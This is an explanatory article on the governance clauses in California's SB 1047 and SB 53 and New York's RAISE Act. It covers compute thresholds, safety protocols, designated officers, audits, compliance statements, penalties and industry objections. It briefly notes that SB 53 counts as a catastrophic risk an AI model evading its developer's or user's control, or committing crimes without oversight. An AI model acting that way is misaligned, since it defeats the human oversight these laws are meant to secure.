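# Internal governance requirements in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

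## What the laws cover and what a governance clause is

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York followed that December. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own. The laws aim to prevent disasters on the scale of a biological attack or a cyberattack on a power grid. Some provisions deal with the models, such as whether a company may release a dangerous one. Others deal with the company itself: who is accountable for safety, how the company decides that a model is ready, and who checks that decision.

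Three measures in California and New York have addressed the internal governance of frontier AI developers. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a description of their internal governance and follow it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in a form close to SB 1047, and nine months later the state replaced that text with one modelled on SB 53.

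- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it, on the dating of the Longterm Wiki.
- 12 June 2025: both houses in New York pass the first RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).
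- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, having agreed with legislators to change it.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the changes to the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
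- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect in its final form.

New York enacted the RAISE Act in two steps, using a state practice called the chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate changes with the legislative leaders and the sponsor, then sign the original on the understanding that a second bill will follow. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that the RAISE Act reached Hochul's desk only in December, six months after the June vote. The second bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) took up in January, repealed the entire June text and replaced it with a new one. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March 2026, so it seems to have been in force,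 on paper, for about a week.

### Who falls under each version

Every version uses the same base threshold of more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps) in training a model. The versions differ in what they add to that threshold and in how bad an outcome must be for the law to cover it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | First RAISE Act (June 2025) | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
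| Training computation | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations |
| Cost of that computation | over $100 million | over $100 million | no test |
| Models built from other models | fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at over $10 million | distilled, at over $5 million | no separate test |
| Size of the developer | no test | over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models in total | over $500 million in group revenue the year before |
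| People harmed | "mass casualties", without a number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | more than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | at least $500 million | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion |

In SB 1047 a model had to meet both the computation test and the cost test. The developer estimated the cost itself, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. It needed the estimate early because the bill's main duties began before training. A company also counted as a developer if it fine-tuned someone else's large model on a large enough scale, meaning that it trained the finished model on further data to adjust it. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computation thresholds by regulation.

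The first RAISE Act kept the two main tests and replaced the fine-tuning test with a test for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one of similar ability. Distillation can produce much of a frontier model's capability for far less money, so a law based only on the cost of the small model would miss it. The New York State Senate's interim print of 3 June 2025 set no minimum cost for distilled models themselves and put the $5 million figure in the definition of the developer instead. The text that passed nine days later moved the figure to the distilled model. It also counted only the final training run towards a model's cost, which excluded spending on experiments and abandoned runs.

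SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. It has no cost test. Every frontier developer has a few duties, including publishing a short report with each new model and reporting serious incidents. The internal governance duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The final RAISE Act uses the same definitions almost word for word. Chip Dispatch names two companies that have to register with New York under the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic.

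Different companies are covered when the test is a company's revenue rather than a model's cost. A well-funded young firm that spends $150 million on one training run but has hardly any customers would have been fully covered by SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. Under SB 53, the governance duties don't apply to it until its revenue grows. An established company that used cheaper chips to perform 10^26 operations for $60 million would have fallen outside the older texts but is covered by the newer ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compared the Californian law with the June RAISE Act, also predicted that the two tests would cover different groups of companies. Under the affiliate rule, a small laboratory that belongs to a parent with high revenue counts as large.

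### The harms at issue

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the term "critical harm". SB 53 and the final RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to a harm of the stated size. Under all four, the harm must both reach the stated size and come about in one of a few listed ways.

SB 1047 listed harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also had a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The first RAISE Act had no catch-all and no separate entry for cyberattacks. It made a developer responsible for what other people did with a model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, their conduct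 was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm.

SB 53 covers expert-level help with the same classes of weapon, as well as cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Its remaining entry, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", is newly listed as a separate category. The deaths or damage must arise from a single incident, so a series of small accidents does not count as a catastrophe. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the casualty figure and the routes to harm as if either were enough, but the statute requires both.

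These definitions limit everything the laws require inside a company. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to describe how it organises staff who work on biased hiring tools, defamation or the effects of chatbots on children, however many such staff it has.

### Governance clauses and three ways to draft them

A governance clause is a provision about how a developer organises responsibility, decisions and checks inside the firm, rather than what its models may do. SB 1047 had both kinds of rule. Its rules about models prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required the ability to shut a model down completely. Its governance clauses required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, hire an outside auditor every year and have a top officer sign a yearly statement. The distinction is not always sharp.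 Both Californian texts require an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers, which protects the employees but also puts their reports in front of officers and directors every quarter.

Suppose a legislature worries that commercial managers will overrule a company's safety staff. It has three drafting techniques available.

A law can require a particular governance structure through a prescriptive clause. An invented example might read: "Every developer shall appoint a safety officer who has the power to stop a release." A company without such an officer is in breach from the first day, even if nothing has gone wrong, and an enforcer can establish the breach by asking who the officer is. But the legislature has to decide which structure works and apply it to companies that differ a good deal from one another.

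A disclosure clause requires a company to describe its governance structure. For example, it might read, "Every developer shall publish an account of who in the company can stop a release." A company could comply by answering that only the head of sales has that power. Any pressure to do better has to come from the people who read the answer, such as employees, customers, journalists or legislators when they next consider the subject.

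A law can also order a company to follow its own published description: "Every developer shall handle its releases in the way its published account says." The company's description then supplies the content of the clause. If the company has written that a committee of five votes on every release, and it then releases a model without a vote, it has broken the law, even though the law itself doesn't require a committee. If it has written only that its leadership takes safety into account, an enforcer will struggle to find a commitment the company could break. How much such a clause achieves therefore depends on how specific the company makes its description.

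A statute can use several of these at once. SB 1047 used all three. It required a developer to designate senior personnel, publish a safety protocol, and ensure that the protocol was "implemented as written". SB 53 and the final RAISE Act rely mainly on the description and the duty to follow it, and a large developer that departs from its own document faces a civil penalty. The duty to follow a published document was there from the start, and the main change between 2024 and 2026 was the loss of the required structures around it.

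### The voluntary frameworks that came before

Some developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 1047 came to a vote, so the legislatures did not invent this kind of document either. In such a framework, a company sets risk thresholds in advance and says how it will test its models against them and what it will do to keep the risk below them.

In May 2024, three months before that vote, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed a common set of promises at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that leading developers would publish frameworks before the next summit, in France, "unless they have already done so". Most of the promises concerned assessing and reducing risk. The sixth, as worded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit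 2024*, committed the signatories to keep the earlier promises by, among other things, developing and reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks and assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

This Seoul commitment is close in substance to SB 1047's later requirement to assign responsibility to particular people, though it did not specify how senior those people should be. It was also voluntary, so a signatory that assigned no roles broke a promise and risked its reputation.

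Both states later wrote this history into their laws. In SB 53's opening findings, the California Legislature said that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The New York State Senate repeated the finding almost word for word in 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* was a little more sceptical, saying that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the large companies "already claim to follow". Until January 2026, no American frontier AI law required a company to do what it claimed.

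## SB 1047 in 2024: a responsible officer, a signed statement and an audit

SB 1047 would have made companies' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory and required designated people inside and outside each company to check that it followed its framework. Because of the veto, no developer had to comply, but New York's legislators later copied the audit clause into their own bill.

Before training a "covered model" (one above the bill's thresholds), a developer needed protection against theft, the ability to shut the model down, a written safety and security protocol, and senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol.

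### What the protocol had to contain

The text that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 defined the protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a model's risks over its whole life. The document had to make compliance with it a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or of giving outsiders access to it. Section 22603(a)(3) listed nine things that the protocol had to do:

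- (A) specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm;
- (B) state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed them;
- (C) identify a procedure for testing whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk;
- (D) explain how the tests took account of changes that people might make to the model after training;
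- (E) explain how the tests covered the possibility that someone might use the model to make such changes, or to build another dangerous model;
- (F) describe how the developer would meet its obligations under the law;
- (G) describe how it would put the required safeguards in place;
- (H) describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown;
- (I) describe the procedure for changing the protocol.

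Item (B) ruled out vague commitments. "We test our models thoroughly before release" would have failed because two honest people could disagree about whether six days of testing was thorough. A company could instead have written, "Three outside biologists test every model for at least fifteen working days before release, and the head of safety signs their report." Anyone with access to the records could have counted the days and looked for the signature. Item (B) did not address whether fifteen days was enough, since a one-day test would have been just as easy to verify. Item (A) and the general duty of reasonable care covered whether the test was adequate.

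A full shutdown, the subject of item (H), meant stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled, which excluded copies of an openly released model on other people's computers. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown but did not specify when they had to do so. Each company would have chosen its own conditions, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), and would then have been bound by them, because section 22603(a)(4) required it to implement its protocol as written. A developer carrying out a shutdown also had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

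The bill weakened item (I) by allowing a company to change its protocol at any time. The company had to follow its stated amendment procedure, keep the records and dates of all revisions for as long as the model was available plus five years, and publish any materially changed version within 30 days. It could therefore have shortened a test and released the model before publishing the change, so long as the shorter test still amounted to reasonable care.

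Developers had to publish the protocol "conspicuously" and send the same version to the Attorney General. They could redact a passage only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential under state or federal law. The Attorney General could see the full version on request, but the public could not get it through a public records request.

Publication also made item (F), in effect, a disclosure clause about internal governance. The developer's obligations under the law included appointing people to take charge of the protocol, so the protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would do that.

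### Who had to check it

Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that it implemented the protocol as written, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These people had to oversee the employees and contractors working on the model, and to monitor and report on implementation.

The clause set no minimum rank or number of people, and it did not specify who should receive their reports. The designated senior personnel did not need the power to stop a release. They did not have to be independent of the commercial side either, so a company could have designated its head of product. The bill also did not require a safety committee, a board vote or any particular procedure for deciding that a model was ready. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, presented this flexibility as a merit: developers were "free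 to determine how they will implement" their protocols. Critics of prescriptive clauses could fairly object to the yearly audit, but the duty to designate someone was very light.

The audit clause covered some of what the designation clause left out. From 1 January 2026, a developer had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted material. Section 22603(e)(4)(C) required the audit report to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The duty to designate did not mention empowerment, so a developer could lawfully appoint someone without real authority. But an auditor would then have to assess that person's authority in a report that the company had to publish, subject to the same limits on redaction. The report also had to list any breaches the auditor found and carry the lead auditor's signature.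 The state's Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for these audits by January 2027.

Section 22603(f) dealt with the top of the company. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance to the Attorney General. The first one was due within 30 days of the model's release. It was also due within 30 days of the company's putting the model to some use other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company that used a new model only for its own business would have had to file too. The statement had to cover three matters:

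- the critical harms that the model could reasonably cause, and how large they might be;
- the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company complied with it;
- how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the tests behind the statement and the contact details of any outsiders the officer had relied on.

The last of these would have revealed when an officer had signed carelessly. An officer who had read only a two-page memo from the safety team would have had to tell the Attorney General so, or leave it out and risk filing a false document.

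The bill also opened the anonymous channel for employees, in section 22607(e), to contractors' staff, and required the developer to give anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation. The quarterly reports to officers and directors had to include the developer's response, and could not go to anyone whose own conduct was at issue. The developer had to keep these records for seven years. An employee could also go straight to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not retaliate. The bill counted corporate officers as employees for this purpose, so a designated officer who reported the company was also protected.

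### A year at an invented developer

Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a company called Larch trained a covered model in 2026 for just over $100 million.

In January, before training starts, Larch publishes its protocol, which includes the fifteen-day test by three outside biologists. Larch designates its head of safety as the person responsible for compliance, and she reports to the head of product.

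By late March the model is ready, and Larch has announced a launch for 1 April. The biologists have had six days to test it. The head of product doesn't want to postpone, and the head of safety signs the report anyway. Larch has now broken the law, because it has not implemented its protocol as written. An engineer who knows about the shortened test reports it through the anonymous channel.

Larch releases the model on 1 April and must submit its statement of compliance by 1 May. The chief technology officer signs the statement and, as required, lists what she reviewed, which was the protocol and a summary by the head of safety. She has not seen the testers' log. The statement therefore shows the Attorney General that she relied on the person she was supposed to be checking.

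Before the end of June, Larch must give its officers and directors the engineer's report and its response, leaving out anyone whose conduct is in question, so the head of safety can't keep the report to herself. The chief technology officer learns that the statement she signed was wrong, and the directors learn it at the same time. The engineer has been getting monthly updates. If these give him reason to think Larch is doing nothing, he can take the matter to the Attorney General.

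The auditor arrives in September and compares the test log with the protocol, which takes very little judgement because the protocol specifies fifteen working days. The audit report lists the shortened test as a breach. Its assessment of internal controls includes the finding that the head of safety answers to the head of product and has never delayed a launch. Larch may redact details of the biology tests that could help someone make a weapon, but not the finding about its head of safety merely because it is embarrassing.

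Larch carries out its annual protocol review in December. It could keep the fifteen-day test and have the head of safety report to the chief executive. It could instead use its own amendment procedure to cut the test to six days, but it would then have to publish the shorter test, and a court might later compare it with its rivals' tests. When the next statement of compliance is due in the spring, the chief technology officer can no longer claim ignorance.

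Larch's story depends on an engineer who was willing to speak up and a test log that was accurate. Had the engineer stayed silent and the head of safety altered the log, the auditor, whom Larch chose and paid, might have found nothing. The checks were also slow. The directors heard of the problem up to three months after the launch, and the public heard of it in the autumn. The bill gave neither the engineer nor the auditor any power to hold the model back.

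### What a breach would have cost

Larch would probably not have paid a fine for its shortened test. The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but under section 22606(a)(1) a developer owed a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm didn't have to be a "critical harm", so a violation that injured one person was enough.

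The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. It was 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. For a $100 million training run, the figures are:

- first violation: 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million at most;
- each later violation: 0.30 × $100 million = $30 million at most;
- three violations in all: $10 million + $30 million + $30 million = $70 million at most.

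For a $1 billion run, every figure is ten times as large. The cap did not depend on the company's revenue or the amount of harm. The penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model could not exceed $10 million, even if the violation led to $500 million in damage, although the Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages.

If Larch had never designated anyone, the Attorney General would have had to show that the vacancy led to some harm, or that training a model with no one in charge of safety was already an imminent threat. That would have been hard to prove if Larch was following the rest of its protocol, so the likely civil penalty for the failure to designate alone was zero.

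The Attorney General would still have had other remedies. Section 22606(a)(4) allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without any requirement of harm, so a court could have declared Larch in breach or ordered it to appoint someone. It is less clear how readily a court would have issued such an order. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". Failure to appoint someone might not have met it. The bill also allowed the Attorney General to recover legal fees and costs.

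By appointing no one, Larch would have risked a lawsuit, its own legal bills and a published audit report recording that it had ignored one of the easiest requirements in the bill. Its chief technology officer could not truthfully have signed the statement of compliance. Appointing someone would have been far cheaper, and most companies would surely have done it. The auditor's published assessment would have been the only pressure on them to give that person any authority.

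Retaliation against an employee could bring a separate penalty under the state's Labor Code. Auditors and the operators of large computing clusters faced fines in fixed amounts, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. The clause on auditors seems to contain a drafting error. It cites the paragraph on publishing the audit report, but the ban on knowing misrepresentations is in the next paragraph.

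### How the protocol bore on reasonable care

The protocol could also have affected the outcome of a lawsuit about harm. Several of the bill's duties required a developer to take "reasonable care", meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. This is the usual test in negligence cases, and it is hard to apply to a technology with few settled practices. Section 22606(b) gave courts four considerations, "relevant but not conclusive":

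- the quality of the developer's protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Together these would have made it risky to write a weak protocol just because it was easy to follow. If Larch had promised a one-day test and run it every time, it would have followed its protocol perfectly, but a court could still have held the protocol's quality against it. Suppose instead that Larch had promised fifteen days of testing and done only six, and someone had then used the model to cause an injury that the other nine days might have prevented. The test log would have been strong evidence against the company. A failure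 to designate senior personnel could also have mattered in that case, as a sign that nobody was making sure staff followed the protocol.

The comparison with other developers would have made each company's legal position depend partly on its competitors' documents, which the bill required them to publish. If two rivals had extended their biology tests to thirty days, Larch's fifteen would have looked worse even if Larch had changed nothing. Conversely, if all the large developers had written poor protocols, each could have cited the others' protocols in its own defense.

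### How the clauses changed between February and August

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, then called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February 2024. The introduced version already required designated senior personnel, checkable requirements, shutdown conditions and a procedure for changing the protocol. Later drafts changed how compliance with these clauses would be checked and the consequences of breaking them.

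| | 16 April | 3 July | Final text, end of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | designated senior personnel conduct them, using third parties "as appropriate" | outside auditor every year from 2028 | outside auditor every year from 2026 |
| Yearly statement by a top officer | certification under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency | the same | statement without penalty of perjury, to the Attorney General |
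| Protocol | copy to the new agency | copy to the new agency | published with redactions, and sent to the Attorney General |
| Civil penalty | any violation; 10 or 30 percent of development cost, excluding labour | any violation from 2026; 10 or 30 percent of computing cost | only for harm or imminent risk; 10 or 30 percent of computing cost |
| Injunction | only for harm or imminent risk | only for harm or imminent risk | no such condition in the text |

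The new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the companies' certifications and protocols and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The bill's 8 April text required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly certification. The California Legislature added the penalty of perjury in the 16 April version. From then until August, the bill would have made an officer who knowingly signed a false certification risk criminal prosecution, the most personal form of accountability in any version.

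Until June, the bill let a developer avoid most of the governance duties by determining before training that its model would have no hazardous capability and certifying this under penalty of perjury. The developer could then train the model without a protocol or designated senior personnel. Business groups objected that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in a model that didn't exist yet. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing, but it removed the exemption against those groups' wishes, so that every developer of a covered model would have to "create governance programs". It also added the requirement for an account of how the signing officer had verified compliance.

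The audit provisions went through the most versions. The early drafts left audits to the designated senior personnel, who could bring in outsiders. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quoted an objection from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill: "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". The committee thought that independent audits might be critical. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee made them mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model.

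That version lasted about two weeks. On 3 July the California Legislature replaced the certificate with a yearly report, so an auditor could criticise a release but no longer block one. The same amendments removed audits from the designated senior personnel's duties and required the auditor to assess those people's "designation and empowerment". They also left the duty to designate ending with "monitoring and reporting on implementation", a fragment of a longer list that no longer quite fits the sentence.

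Wiener announced the largest changes on 15 August, and the California Legislature's record shows amendments on 19 and 22 August. They reversed the conditions for fines and injunctions. Under the July text, a developer that designated nobody could have owed up to 10 percent of its computing costs, or $10 million on a $100 million run, but a court could have ordered it to fill the post only if its model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Under the August text, a court could in principle order the appointment, but the developer no longer faced a fine for failing to make it. Calvin explained the change as a response to worries about "premature enforcement". Losing the fine seriously weakened the governance clause, because a company can break such a clause for years, or indefinitely, without anything going wrong.

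The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and renamed the certification a statement of compliance. An officer who lied in the statement would still have been subject to existing law on filing false documents with a public agency. The four considerations for courts assessing reasonable care had not been part of the duties before, but they resembled a list in the April draft that the Frontier Model Division was to use in proposing jury instructions.

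After complaints about overhead, the amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. The spring drafts had required developers to file their protocols with the Division, which would have reviewed the yearly certifications and published summaries of its findings. With the Division gone, developers would have had to publish the protocols and audit reports and send copies to the Attorney General. The public would have seen much more than under the spring drafts, but no state official would have been required to read the documents.

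## The 2024 veto and California's 2025 expert report

The August amendments met several demands that companies and business groups had been making since the spring. In their letters, they objected in detail to two of SB 1047's governance clauses, the signed statement and the outside audit. The main industry letters contained no objection to the duty to designate senior personnel. Most of the opposition concerned other matters, such as liability, open-source models and whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all.

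### What companies and critics objected to

SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and nine other business groups opposed the bill in a letter of 8 May. They complained of vague standards, harsh penalties and liability for other people's misuse of a model. They also opposed the planned Frontier Model Division, preferring to wait for federal and international standards. On governance, they objected that companies would have to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury when the necessary certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". They disliked the requirement to send monthly updates, with no end date, to employees who reported problems. They wanted developers to keep their safety documents in-house rather than file them with the state.

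Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, attacked the governance clauses most directly. Its chief legal officer wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August, when the bill still included the penalty of perjury. He argued that officers would have to swear to predictions, such as how much harm a model might do, and could be prosecuted for leaving out a remote disaster. Lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, he argued, which would make the statements less informative. He also objected to the yearly audit because auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply and small companies would struggle with the cost.

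The fear of prosecution seems overstated. The same letter acknowledges that perjury in California requires knowledge of the facts, so an officer whose honest estimate proved wrong would have had a good defence. The prediction about lawyers is more convincing, since companies already pad the risk sections of their financial filings. The lack of benchmarks would have made it hard for an auditor to judge whether a model was safe, but not whether a company had run the tests it promised.

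In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any harm occurred, the state could sue only if a company failed to develop, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company was liable.

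Anthropic based this proposal on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company argued that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division and the references to perjury from the bill, and they did both in August. It also wanted to narrow the whistleblower provisions and exclude contractors' staff from them.

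The July letter didn't mention designated senior personnel or audits. But under Anthropic's plan, the state could have sued a company for not designating anyone only if the company's own protocol had promised a designated person. Companies would still have had to implement their protocols, so the plan was already close to what SB 53 later required.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, after the amendments, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. This time it raised concerns about the audits. A state agency would set binding requirements for auditors, who would have to assess compliance with the whole bill, including the broad duty of reasonable care. Anthropic worried that this could indirectly bring back detailed state control, and had a similar concern about injunctions before any harm. But it did not oppose outside auditing in general,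 and listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable.

In its August letter, Anthropic also warned that under a system relying on publication alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It therefore wanted stronger incentives as well, through liability, insurance or private regulators. It thought prescriptive rules might make more sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years (2026 or 2027).

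OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day for different reasons. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. He mentioned the safety protocols only as an example of a state taking on national security work, and did not object to designated officers, audits or signed statements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto the next day. It called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts and deter small businesses from using open-source models.

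Several other critics were mainly concerned about open-source models. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked for changes to protect open-source developers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would penalise developers and hamper academic research. Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

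Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made a similar point about standards in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements, and she feared that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off. But she supported the whistleblower provisions. LAist reported that the large technology companies said little about those provisions in their letters to lawmakers.

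### The veto message

In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) gave these reasons for rejecting the bill:

- It selected models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It might curtail innovation that serves the public good.
- It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.
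- It lacked a basis in "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and regulation had to keep pace with the technology.

None of these objections was about designated officers, audits or signed statements. Newsom's summary of the bill mentions only "certain safeguards and policies" and the Board of Frontier Models, a state body that the final text would have created. He objected to which systems the "stringent standards" applied to, though that phrase can be stretched to include the governance clauses. A bill that met his objection by covering smaller models in high-risk uses could have kept every governance clause in SB 1047, and would have imposed them on more companies.

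Newsom also agreed with part of Wiener's case, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that California had a role in regulating AI's national security implications and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The blogger thezvi, annotating the veto message, objected that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That fairly describes the part of the bill that the state later enacted, but it leaves out the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

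In his veto message, the governor did not tell legislators to remove the responsible officer when drafting a new bill, though he may have had other reasons for the veto that he did not make public.

### The working group

In the same month as the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on how to govern generative AI: Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 less than two months earlier. In December, their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would take comments on a draft and publish a final report by summer 2025.

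*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in draft on 18 March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. It set out principles for legislators and took no position on any particular bill. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The working group answered that governments often have to act before the evidence is complete, and that they can choose rules that produce more evidence.

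The California Report on Frontier AI Policy begins its case for transparency with how little outsiders know, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they publish. Developers averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for what they do to reduce those risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use. The index's average total score had risen from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) noted in its comments on the draft. But developers still scored low on disclosing how they reduce risks, which a safety framework is supposed to cover.

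Journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm from a technology, so they need information about companies' risk management as much as officials do. Publishing it would also help a government judge whether it needs stricter rules and direct its limited enforcement staff to the worst cases. Companies might compete on safety if customers and rivals could compare their practices. Much of the information already exists inside the companies, so publishing it should cost them fairly little.

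Bommasani and colleagues also considered how the First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is highly subjective. By that test, a rule requiring a company to publish who approves its releases seems more likely to be upheld than one requiring an officer to forecast how much harm a model might do.

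The working group partly shared Newsom's view on thresholds. It advised against using training computation alone, except perhaps as a first filter, because computation is a poor guide to risk. But it also advised against general measures of company size, since a small company can build an influential model. SB 53 nevertheless later combined a computation threshold with a revenue test.

### The historical cases

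Much of the report's case for disclosure comes from three industries in which early decisions had lasting consequences. The first is the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread beyond his control and infected 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. By the time the network became commercial, its weaknesses were difficult to remove. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should build in safety early.

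Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they publicly cast doubt on the same findings. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. Litigation eventually revealed what the companies knew, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

The oil industry's record is similar. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, predicted a 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with reasonable accuracy while the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. The working group drew its principle of "trust but verify" from this history, meaning that a government should use what companies know about their own products and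 have someone independent check what they say.

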